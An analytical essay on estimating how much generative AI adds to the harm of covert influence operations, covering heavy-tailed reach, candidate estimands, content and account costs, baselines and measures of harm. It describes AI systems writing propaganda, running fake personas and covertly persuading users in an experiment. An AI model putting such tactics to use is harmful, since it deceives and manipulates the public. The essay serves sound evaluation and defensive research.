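# Estimating AI uplift to influence operations when a few viral posts do most of the harm

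## Influence operations, uplift and heavy tails

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway public debate or political decisions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes one that investigators named "Fish Food". Its operators had links to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram and X, and used ChatGPT to write social media posts in several languages. At least once, a user generated seven tweets from a single prompt. The investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Of those six, the most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and the least-viewed had 57.

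The accounts' follower counts also differed widely. On 26 January 2026, the account behind the most-seen tweet had over 600,000 followers, and the account behind the least-seen had 827. OpenAI inferred that follower count probably mattered more than the AI origin of the text. This is a sensible explanation for the gap of more than 2,600 to one in views, because AI wrote all six tweets and so AI authorship cannot account for the difference. But the inference rests on only six tweets with different wordings, and the follower counts come from a single day, which may not be the day the tweets were posted.

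The batch is much less useful for judging whether AI made the operation more harmful. That would require knowing what the same accounts would have posted without ChatGPT and how many people would have seen it. Because the audiences are so unequal in size, the answer would depend heavily on one or two large accounts.

### Operations, reach and cascades

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines influence operations by their concealment, whether the message is true or false and whoever spreads it. An accurate news story counts if a government pushes it through fake local accounts, while a false rumour that someone sincerely repeats under their own name does not. Some operators want to change minds, some try to stir people who already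 agree with them into action, and some only want to distract people from an unwelcome story by flooding them with alternatives.

The X accounts in the Fish Food batch declared no connection to Rybar. In August 2026, OpenAI described a more recent case in which the operators very likely worked from Russia. They told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their location in the comments it wrote.

All of these aims require an audience. Reach is the number of people who see a piece of content, or the number of views when people can't be counted. The Fish Food figures are views, which can exceed the number of people because one person may see a tweet more than once. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the top end of the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which grades how far an operation's content spreads beyond its starting community and platform.

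A post reaches the account's own followers and, if some of them reshare it, their followers too. A cascade is an original post together with all the reshares that descend from it, and cascade size is the number of accounts that posted or reshared the item. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter and distinguished "broadcast" growth, in which many people take the item from one source, from "viral" growth over many generations of resharing. Its results suggest that popularity depends largely on the size of the largest single broadcast, which fits OpenAI's reading of the Fish Food batch. Because cascade size leaves out people who see a post without resharing it, a large account's tweet may reach 150,000 people but have a cascade of only a few accounts.

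### What uplift compares

Uplift here means the difference between the harm actors cause with access to AI and the harm the same actors would cause without it. Elsewhere in AI evaluation, the word usually means a change in what people can do, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The distinction matters for influence operations because AI may help an operator write faster and in better English without increasing the number of people who see the result.

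The same guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The caution is sound, since uplift can be zero or negative. In another operation that OpenAI investigated, a user who likely worked from Russia sometimes asked ChatGPT for articles without em-dashes to hide that AI had written them. A Ghanaian news website published one of the user's articles after someone had removed the dashes, which left the text garbled.

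There are also reasons to expect uplift above zero, which *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) groups by actors, behaviour and content. Cheaper text may draw in actors who could not previously afford a campaign. Existing operators may scale up or adopt tactics that used to cost too much, such as tailoring messages to individuals. Propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture may write more convincingly, and their text may be harder to trace because each version is new. The paper presents these as possibilities, and how much any of them adds to the harm has to be measured.

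Uplift is the gap between how people perform with AI and how they perform without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studies of harmful uplift, the people without AI keep web search, documentation and their other usual resources. Taking those away would make them look less capable than they are and inflate the apparent effect of AI. The framework also includes a condition in which the AI works alone, but that condition does not measure uplift.

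In the no-AI case for Fish Food, Rybar would still have its staff, its budget and whatever access it had to large accounts. The account with 600,000 followers might have posted something else that day and drawn the same 150,000 views, in which case its tweet may have added no uplift. This has some support, since OpenAI noted that the accounts also seem to have posted material that its models did not generate. Alternatively, the operators might have had nothing suitable to give the account, and we can't tell from the batch which would have happened.

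Evaluators cannot observe the same operation both with and without AI, so they need a baseline from elsewhere, and the literature does not provide much of one. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) found that most work on known influence operations consists of separate case studies that nobody has put into a common form. They also reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Nine claimed to measure impact, but all nine were one-off surveys or laboratory experiments, testing, for example, whether people could tell AI content from human content. They could not show how far a post spreads online.

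Counting an operation's output is no substitute for measuring its reach. Lai and colleagues point out that the relationship between the amount of content produced and the size of the audience is complex and nonlinear. An operation that uses AI to publish ten times as many posts may reach ten times as many people, or hardly any more.

### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

AI uplift to influence operations is hard to estimate partly because audiences are spread so unevenly across posts. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) covers 135 items that a Russia-aligned campaign, Operation Overload, posted on X in the first three months of 2025. Roughly 40% of the videos combined what appeared to be real footage of academics, reporters or police with AI-generated audio. One video, which falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, passed 4.2 million views after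 a well-known conspiracy account shared it. The other items drew little attention from real users, and ISD traced most of the likes and shares to a network of bots.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Human height does not have a heavy tail. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman reports that the tallest adult man on record, at 272 cm, was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, at 57 cm. The largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Even among the six Fish Food tweets, which came from one prompt, the ratio of largest to smallest is more than 2,600.

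The best way to see the difference is to plot, for each size x, the share of posts at or above that size. This share is P(X ≥ x), where X is the size of a post picked at random. Every such curve starts at 1, and the difference lies in how it falls. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. About one man in 13 is then at least 190 cm tall, one in 470 is at least 200 cm, and one in 110,000 is at least 210 cm. Going from 190 to 200 cm cuts the share by a factor of about 36, and going from 200 to 210 cm cuts it by a factor of more than 200. Each further 10 cm cuts it by a still larger factor, so men much taller than 210 cm effectively do not exist.

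The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, whose curve is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^−α, for x ≥ m.

Here m is the smallest size to which the formula applies, and α is the tail index, which sets how fast the curve falls. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.4, posts ten times larger are about 25 times rarer (10^1.4 ≈ 25), and the ratio is the same from 100 to 1,000 views as from 100,000 to a million. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope −α.

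Papers differ in which exponent they report. Newman uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is the tail index plus 1. His figure of 2.40 for visits to websites by a group of AOL users on one day in 1997 therefore corresponds to a tail index of 1.4.

The tail index α determines whether the mean and variance are finite. Posts become 10^α times rarer with each tenfold step up in size, but each one adds ten times as much to the total. If α is greater than 1, each step contributes less than the one below it, and the mean is αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, each step contributes at least as much as the one below it, so there is no finite mean. The variance depends on squared sizes, which grow a hundredfold with each step, so it is finite only if α is greater than 2. An α of 2 or less is a serious problem for an evaluator, because the textbook margin of error for an average is calculated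 from the variance.

A heavy-tailed model of views per post can have an infinite mean, even though the average of any actual sample is finite. As Newman explains, the averages of successive samples fluctuate wildly and are occasionally enormous, so the figure from one study is a poor guide to the next. Strictly speaking, the mean and variance of real audience sizes are always finite, because a platform has a limited number of users. But that limit is so far above the audience of a typical post that samples of ordinary size can behave as if it did not exist.

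The formula also implies that, for α greater than 1, the top fraction p of posts gets p^(1−1/α) of all views. At α = 1.4, the top 1% of posts gets 0.01^(1−1/1.4), or about 27%, of the views. By comparison, the tallest 1% of men in the height example account for about 1.1% of the total height.

| Tail index α | Finite mean? | Finite variance? | Share of posts at least 1,000 times the minimum size | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
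|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No | No | 1 in 500 | Approaches 100% as the sample grows |
| 1.2 | Yes | No | 1 in 4,000 | 46% |
| 1.4 | Yes | No | 1 in 16,000 | 27% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 in 1 billion | 4.6% |

Even a small drop in α, from 1.4 to 1.2, raises the top 1%'s share of the total from about a quarter to nearly half. The Pareto distribution is also only a model. Newman warns that few real quantities follow it over their whole range, and that most follow it only above some minimum, if at all. Other skewed distributions can span just as many orders of magnitude, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

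### Events that most samples miss

A heavy tail, whatever its exact shape, makes it hard to compare posts made with AI to posts made without. A random sample of 20 of ISD's 135 items would miss the 4.2-million-view video 85% of the time, and anyone relying on such a sample would conclude that the campaign had almost no audience. OpenAI (2025) described an operation whose core X account, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers in August 2025 and had never received more than four retweets on a post. A harmless operation would produce that record, but so might an operation like Overload in the months before its one big success.

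Goel and colleagues explain that large cascades are so rare that researchers must observe a very large number of events to find even one. To measure uplift, an evaluator needs enough of them to tell posts made with AI apart from posts made without it. Suppose that one post in 1,000 passes some harmful threshold without AI, and that AI doubles the rate to two in 1,000. In a study with 200 independent posts in each group, there is about a 55% chance that neither group would contain such a post, in which case the data would show no sign of the doubling.

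## Deciding which kind of uplift to estimate

AI uplift could take several forms. AI might double the share of posts that pass a harmful threshold, let an operator publish ten times as many posts, or increase the reach of only the largest posts. A study designed to detect one of these changes can easily miss another, so an evaluator has to choose an estimand, the exact quantity the study will estimate, before collecting any data.

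### Four factors of expected harm

Take a high threshold, such as 10,000 views, and call any post that reaches it an exceedance. The expected harm from an operation's exceedances is

H = N × p × s × h.

N is the number of posts, p is the chance that a post reaches the threshold, s is the mean size of the posts that reach it, and h is the average harm per person reached. Suppose an operation publishes 5,000 posts, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting at least 10,000 views. It can expect five posts to reach this threshold. If the sizes of those posts follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.4, their expected size is 35,000 views, so the expected harm, H, is the harm done by 175,000 views.

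This leaves out every post below the threshold, and together those posts may have most of the audience. At α = 1.4, if only the top 1% of posts pass the threshold, the rest have about 73% of all views. Leaving them out is reasonable if a false story does little damage until journalists or politicians notice it. If every view does equal harm, the threshold should be much lower.

AI could push any of the factors up or down. Cheaper text should raise N, although platforms may remove accounts faster if they learn to recognise AI-written posts. Posts may pass the threshold more often if AI makes them well written, and less often if it makes them dull or garbled. After that, a post's spread depends heavily on who shares it. The USAID video, for example, spread widely when a conspiracy account shared it. AI has less influence over who shares a post, though a convincing fake voice may persuade someone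 with a large account to do so.

Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure only h. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 participants and found that a conversation with a chatbot changed political attitudes about as much as a persuasive video did. Google DeepMind (2026) also compared people who talked to an AI with a non-AI baseline group. Both designs showed participants the message directly, so they cannot show whether AI affects N, p or s.

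A Russian-linked website offers field evidence on two of the factors. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that copied other outlets' articles until September 2023, then began rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3. After the switch, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before it. In a survey of 880 American adults, its articles about the war in Ukraine were about as persuasive after the switch as before, and the site was about as credible. So N went up while h stayed roughly the same, although something other than AI may have changed at the site too. The study did not measure how many people each article reached, so the 2.4 is not an estimate of uplift in harm.

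The factors can also affect one another. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, and operators exploit this by posting identical text from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when AI rewords the message each time. If repetition still makes the claim more believable, a larger N also raises h, and an experiment that shows each participant only one message won't detect that effect.

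### What cheaper text does to the number of posts

The main argument for a larger N is cost. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out what Russian operations paid people to write. Reported wages ran from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and reported output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an expected cost of about $0.44 a post. With a language model, a worker reviews drafts instead of writing them, and a usable post costs

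(w/(kL) + c) / q.

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, k is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, c is the cost of generating a draft, and q is the share of drafts that are usable. Since c is about a cent, the model saves money roughly when k is greater than 1/q. A worker who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even if one draft in four is usable.

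Musser let k vary from 2 to 10 and found that, on average, using the model saves money once more than 25% of its drafts are usable. If 75% are usable, the model cuts the cost of content by about 67%, or $3 million over ten million tweets. The 95% range for that saving is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, because the evidence on wages and output comes from a few job advertisements and news reports.

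A newer comparison suggests a larger saving, but its AI figures exclude human review, which accounts for most of the cost in Musser's model. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ten human-written articles a day cost about $4,500 a month, while the same volume costs $0.30 through Google's Gemini or $9 with a self-hosted model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged about one-fifteenth as much for GPT-4.1 as it had for GPT-4 in early 2023, but that saves less than a cent a post when a draft already costs about a cent. Removing the reviewer would save far more, because a fully automated operation pays only for generation, which Musser put at between $0.0006 and $0.024 a post.

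Content is also only part of an operator's budget. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If content takes half the budget, a 67% saving on it lowers the full cost of a post by about a third. The same money then buys 1.5 times as many posts, compared with three times if content were the only expense.

### Three cases at a tail index of 1.4

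Three simple cases show how differently these changes appear in data. Each starts from a tail index of 1.4, which is consistent with data on how posts spread without AI.

(a) AI lets an operator publish ten times as many posts, each with the same prospects as before. Expected total reach also grows tenfold. The reach of the typical largest post grows only about 5.2 times, because it scales with N^(1/α), where N is the number of posts and α is 1.4. If every post gets at least 100 views, the median size of the largest post rises from about 18,000 views with 1,000 posts to about 94,000 with 10,000.

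(b) *Every post gets 20% more reach.* A post that would have had 8,500 views now has 10,200 and passes the 10,000 threshold. The number of posts above the threshold is multiplied by 1.2^1.4, a 29% increase, and this holds for any threshold in the Pareto tail. Total views rise by only 20%, but H rises by 29% because posts that used to fall just short now count in full.

(c) *A heavier tail.* AI doesn't change the distribution of views below 100, so the same share of posts passes 100, but above 100 α falls from 1.4 to 1.3. Among posts that pass 100 views, the share that also passes 10,000 rises by 58%, from one in 631 to one in 398, and mean views rise by 24%, from 350 to about 433. The increase is larger at higher view counts, and posts with at least a million views become 2.5 times as common.

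How much harm the heavier tail adds depends on how many views a post needs before it does harm. If every view counts equally, total harm rises by at most 24%. If only posts above 10,000 views do harm, there are 58% more of them and they average 24% more views, so H nearly doubles.

### Five candidate estimands

The most direct estimand is expected total harm (H) with AI minus expected total harm without it. This difference reflects all four factors and is closest to what policymakers want to know. The threshold for harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's safety framework (2025) similarly refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The difference is also the hardest to estimate, since it requires a value for harm per person and an average over a heavy tail.

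The other four usually compare individual posts. The ratio of means is the average size of AI-assisted posts divided by the average size of comparison posts. The exceedance rate ratio is the share of AI-assisted posts above a threshold divided by the share of comparison posts above it. The ratio of extreme quantiles compares the sizes that only a tiny fraction of posts reach, such as one in 10,000. It usually needs special estimators because few samples contain such posts. The difference in tail index is α with AI minus α without it.

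The table shows each estimand for the three cases. The threshold is 10,000 views, and the difference in harm is a percentage of the harm without AI. The quantiles in case (c) are based on the assumption that one post in ten passes 100 views.

| Estimand | Question it answers | (a) Ten times the posts | (b) 20% more reach | (c) α falls to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected total harm | How much extra harm does AI cause? | +900% | +29% | +96% |
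| Ratio of means | How much further does an average post reach? | 1 (missed) | 1.2 | At most 1.24 |
| Exceedance rate ratio | How much more often does a post pass the threshold? | 1 (missed) | 1.29 | 1.58, but 1 (missed) at a threshold of 100 |
| Ratio of extreme quantiles | How much larger is a one-in-10,000 post? | 1 (missed) | 1.2 | 1.46 |
| Difference in tail index | Are very large posts more common relative to large ones? | 0 (missed) | 0 (missed) | −0.1 |

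The tail index α describes only how common very large posts are relative to large ones, so a lower α does not by itself mean more harm. Suppose that in case (c) AI also halved the share of posts passing 100 views. AI-assisted posts would then be less likely than unassisted posts to pass any threshold from 100 up to about 102,000 views, and more likely only above that.

For most evaluations, the exceedance rate ratio at a threshold chosen for its link to harm is the most useful of the four per-post measures. It bears directly on p, and one giant post cannot dominate it. But it needs to be paired with a separate estimate of N, and a ratio of 1 does not rule out uplift through the other factors. Similarly, a researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said of uplift studies in general that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out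 uplift on untested ones.

### Posts, accounts and operations

All four per-post measures miss case (a) because they compare individual posts, and the extra posts are no different from the old ones. The simplest remedy is to estimate the change in volume separately and multiply it by the per-post change. If AI multiplied an operation's output by 2.4, as at DC Weekly, and raised its exceedance rate by 29%, the expected number of exceedances would be about 3.1 times as high.

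Multiplying works only if each post causes harm independently of the others, and DC Weekly shows how that assumption can fail. According to Wack and colleagues, most of its articles probably served as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories. One, claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media posts, and members of Congress repeated it. Even if almost nobody read the routine AI-written articles, they may have helped the yacht story by making the site look like a real newspaper. If so, comparing articles individually would wrongly count them as failures.

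Using the account as the unit of analysis can show whether AI helps an account gain followers or post more often, but not whether AI lets the operator run more accounts. It also addresses the problem that posts from one account share an audience, which makes 200 posts from four accounts much less informative than 200 posts from 200 accounts.

The whole operation is the unit that best matches the definition of uplift, and it is easy to use in simulations. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulator of influence campaigns, follows each campaign from start to finish and counts a post only after a simulated civilian has seen it. Real operations are few and very different from one another, and the total for any one of them may depend on a single post. Most evaluators will therefore have to measure posts and infer the uplift to the whole operation from them.

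Even the operation is too narrow a unit if AI draws in new actors. A group that could not afford a campaign without AI causes no harm in the comparison condition, so a ratio would divide by zero. The difference in expected total harm still works, provided the study covers everyone who might run an operation, not just those who already do.

### Why ten times the posts may not bring ten times the reach

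Case (a) assumes that each extra post does as well as the earlier ones. This becomes less likely as volume grows, partly because audiences overlap. Suppose an operation targets a million people and each post reaches a random 1% of them. A hundred posts reach about 634,000 different people. A thousand posts get ten times as many views but reach only 1.6 times as many people, which is almost the entire million. Most operations are too small to reach a whole national audience, but they can quickly reach all of an account's followers.

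Extra posts may also have to be published through accounts with smaller audiences. Suppose an operator already uses its best accounts fully and publishes nine additional posts for every original one, through accounts with a tenth of the audience. By the arithmetic of case (b), each additional post has 0.1^1.4, or about 4%, of an original post's chance of passing a high threshold. The number of posts that pass the threshold rises by 36%, compared with 900% if all accounts were equal.

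Buying more accounts does not solve this. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average cost of verifying a fake account by text message at $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. An American account therefore costs less than one human-written post in Musser's model, but it starts with no followers and may not last long. If each post carries a one-in-1,000 chance that the platform will find and remove the network, it will publish about 1,000 posts on average, however cheap the text is. AI would then speed up the campaign without enlarging it, unless it also made the network easier to replace. After journalists exposed DC Weekly, its operators quickly set up several similar sites.

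Using real people's accounts may loosen the limit. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central organiser uses AI to write a different version of a message for each volunteer, based on that person's past posts. The volunteers already have followers, and their accounts are harder for a platform to treat as fake.

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of an audience. They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a political chatbot and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. Running the chatbot cost about $0.05 per conversation. They estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertising, but this comparison assumes that the chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect in the real world and the video only 1%, the lowest figure from any of the 12 experts they consulted. With the median expert's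 figure of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per voter. The experiment concerned open campaigning, and covert operators may find audiences in other ways, but it suggests that cheaper text alone helps little when attention is the main expense.

### No AI, older AI or freely available models

Uplift also depends on what the operator would use instead. A comparison with no AI measures the technology's total effect, which is useful for judging whether generative AI has changed influence operations. The evaluator still has to specify what the operator would do without AI. DC Weekly's alternative was copying articles, so a comparison with paid writers could give a very different result. A comparison with older AI measures what a new model adds, which matters to a developer about to release one.

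For decisions about restricting access, the relevant comparison is with models that anyone can download. Musser estimates that a model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time saves about $3 million over ten million tweets compared with human writers. But if an open model performs 90% as well, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, Musser's estimate of the value of access to the better one falls below $250,000. Williams and colleagues found that several small open models were about as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at writing election disinformation that passed as human. The gap will have changed since these studies, so an evaluator should test the best open model available at the time.

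A drawback of this comparison is that its baseline changes. Paskov and colleagues point out that improvements in open models can make an old baseline unrealistic, but repeatedly updating the baseline can hide a large change over time. If ten successive models each raised the exceedance rate by 10%, the rate would end up at about 2.6 times its original level, even though no single comparison with the previous model would look alarming.

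OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks measures help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also requires a risk to be "net new" before the company tracks it as a priority. For influence operations, a sound approach is to compare a new model with both a no-AI condition that stays the same across studies and the best model freely available on a stated date. If the free model doubles the exceedance rate compared with no AI, and the new model raises it by a further 10%, the resulting rate is 2.2 times the no-AI rate, but withholding the new model would prevent only the last 10% increase.

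## Choosing a measure of harm

The examples so far have measured harm in views because views are easy to count. People's actions, such as how they vote or whether they get vaccinated, are what matter in the end, but no platform records them alongside a post. Possible measures include reshares, views, distinct people reached, beliefs changed and actions taken. Each is usually closer to harm than the one before it, and harder to observe.

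### From reshares to actions

Anyone can count reshares on an open platform, but an operation can produce them with its own accounts, and it can also fake views. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a commercial service for manipulating Malaysian elections that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. The service's users could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account.

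Fake engagement can make AI look more harmful than it is. If AI makes fake accounts cheaper to run, AI-assisted posts will collect more fake reshares and pass an engagement threshold more often, even if no more people see them. Evaluators should leave out engagement from accounts they can tie to the operation. They should also set the threshold high enough that any fake accounts they missed could not push a post past it on their own.

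Even a count of genuine views doesn't show how many people saw a post. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, posed as ordinary Americans before the 2016 election. Twitter reported 288 million views of its posts and 1.4 million likes, retweets and other interactions. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) treats these figures as extreme upper and lower bounds on the number of people who saw the posts, and the upper bound is about 200 times the lower.

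To count people, the researchers used a survey panel of 1,496 Americans who agreed to share their Twitter account details. They collected the posts of every account each person followed during the eight months before the election. About 63% of users had at least one post from the Russian accounts in their timeline, which scales up to about 32 million Americans. But 1% of the panel, or about 15 people, received 70% of the exposures. Exposures include all posts that people could have seen, because the researchers had no record of which ones they read.

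An operation can fake views more easily than changes of belief, but detecting a change of belief takes a survey and a comparison group. Actions are even harder to detect, partly because ballots are secret. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on smaller actions that researchers can observe, such as switching a donation to another charity or doing a clicking task to raise money.

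SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened otherwise, and treats platform metrics as only intermediate variables. The definition is right, but one post rarely changes behaviour enough to measure. The practical solution is to measure each post's exposure, estimate the effect per exposure in a separate study, and multiply the two.

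### Exposure multiplied by effect

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the clearest example of this method in *Science* in 2024. They combined lab experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million US Facebook users (Allen 2025, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*). Unflagged links that encouraged vaccine scepticism had 46 times the impact of links flagged as misinformation.

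The unflagged links were less persuasive per view, according to MIT Sloan (2024), so they must have had more than 46 times as many views as the flagged ones. One *Chicago Tribune* article, about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination, reached more than 50 million people. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, it had over six times the views of all the flagged content combined. An evaluator who compared only persuasiveness would have wrongly concluded that the flagged links were the main problem.

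These estimates concern intentions, and they extrapolate from an experiment to people scrolling through Facebook. Eady and colleagues looked for effects in ordinary use. They compared each panel member's political views in April 2016 and just before the election, and checked whether the views of people with more exposure to the Russian posts had changed more. They found no meaningful relationship. For 17 of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

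The study estimated that voting shifted 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. A shift of 0.78 points among the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter would be about 400,000 people, so the study does not rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close election. Another reason to expect a small effect is that strong Republicans, who needed little persuading, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. The study was also observational, so people who saw more of the posts may have differed in other ways.

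Experiments with AI find much larger effects, but researchers usually pay participants to focus on the material. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot that argued for one side. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversation was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive than a static message written by AI, a gain of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the static messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

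Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from three US states. After people had used the assistant for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, but the third group finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

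The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one policy question, the shifts were about 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. An evaluator who applied the open conversation's effect to every user of the stealth assistant would overstate the change in attitudes about tenfold.

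Part of the gap arises because basic income never came up for 40% of the stealth group, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. If the stealth instruction had no effect on those people, its effect on the other 60% was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034/0.6). That is about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so most of the gap comes from a weaker effect per exposed person. A passing remark persuades much less than a conversation on the subject, and most social media posts are more like the passing remark. However, the experiment tested an assistant people had come to know, not posts from strangers.

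The effect per exposed person differed about sixfold between the two treatments in this experiment, while views of the six Fish Food tweets varied more than 2,600-fold. For posts that compete for a mass audience, most of the measurement effort should therefore go to reach.

### The Breakout Scale

Multiplying exposure by effect leaves out what happens when a journalist or politician picks up a story. Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale to try to capture this, and he describes its six categories in a Carnegie Endowment essay collection (2022).

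| Category | How far the operation's content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on each of several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically |
| Five | Celebrities, including prominent politicians, amplify it |
| Six | It causes a direct effect on policy or in the real world, or poses a credible risk of one |

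An operation moves up a category by reaching new kinds of audience, not just more people of the same kind. A hyperpartisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One as long as nobody takes its posts elsewhere. One person can lift an operation several categories at once. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually drew no reaction from real users. It jumped from Category Two to Category Five when the leader of the British opposition publicised trade documents that the operation had leaked.

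Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale so that investigators could compare operations quickly from incomplete evidence, and he calls what it measures "potential impact". He argues that going unseen is a sign of failure, but that an operation can be seen and still not succeed. EU DisinfoLab, a research group, compared six frameworks for assessing disinformation and found that only the Breakout Scale and the group's own index for individual hoaxes gave clear, usable guidance on measuring impact.

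The categories are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them, so averaging them gives meaningless results. Suppose nine operations are in Category One and a tenth is in Category Six. Their average is 1.5, the same as that of five operations in Category One and five in Category Two, although only the first group includes an operation that affected policy or threatened to.

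A better measure is the share of operations that reach a given category or higher, such as Category Four. Evaluators can compare this exceedance rate with and without AI. The operations need to be of similar length, because a longer campaign has more chances to reach the threshold. Nimmo recommends treating a long campaign as a series of moments, each with its own category. If each post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching Category Four, an operation with 100 posts has about a 10% chance of reaching it at least once, and one with 1,000 posts has a 63% chance. AI could therefore raise an operation's highest category just by increasing the number of posts.

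The scale is also too coarse to detect modest changes in reach. A post that gains 20% more views will nearly always stay in the same category. And a higher category does not always mean a larger audience, since a report on a small local radio station can count as Category Four while a popular partisan page remains in Category One.

### Operations that do not seek a large audience

Some operations place little value on going viral. In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a commercial service that used Claude to run 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for clients with interests in several countries. According to The Hacker News (2025), Claude wrote the personas' replies and decided when each should comment on, like or reshare real users' posts. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and the operators cared more about lasting a long time than about going viral.

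Anthropic concluded that evaluators need new frameworks, alongside the Breakout Scale, for operations that build relationships and join communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, responds with a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and information inherent to the models. The implied criticism of the Breakout Scale is fair, because a persona that spends a year winning the trust of a Facebook group may never leave Category One.

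But a patient operation can persuade only the people it reaches. Suppose the 100 personas interacted with 30,000 people and moved every one of them by the full 100 points of an attitude scale. An article seen by 50 million people would produce the same total change by moving each reader 0.06 points. If the personas moved people by 10 points, about as much as the chatbot conversations in the British experiments, the article would need to move each reader only 0.006 points. Views per post are the wrong measure of reach for such an operation, but the number of distinct people its personas interacted with over time would still limit how much total persuasion it could achieve.

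We can infer little from this limit about harms other than persuasion. In one operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude imitate the activist's style from about 8,400 posts. The operators then held political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. Another operation wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, where reaching a handful of diplomats might matter more than reaching a million viewers. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

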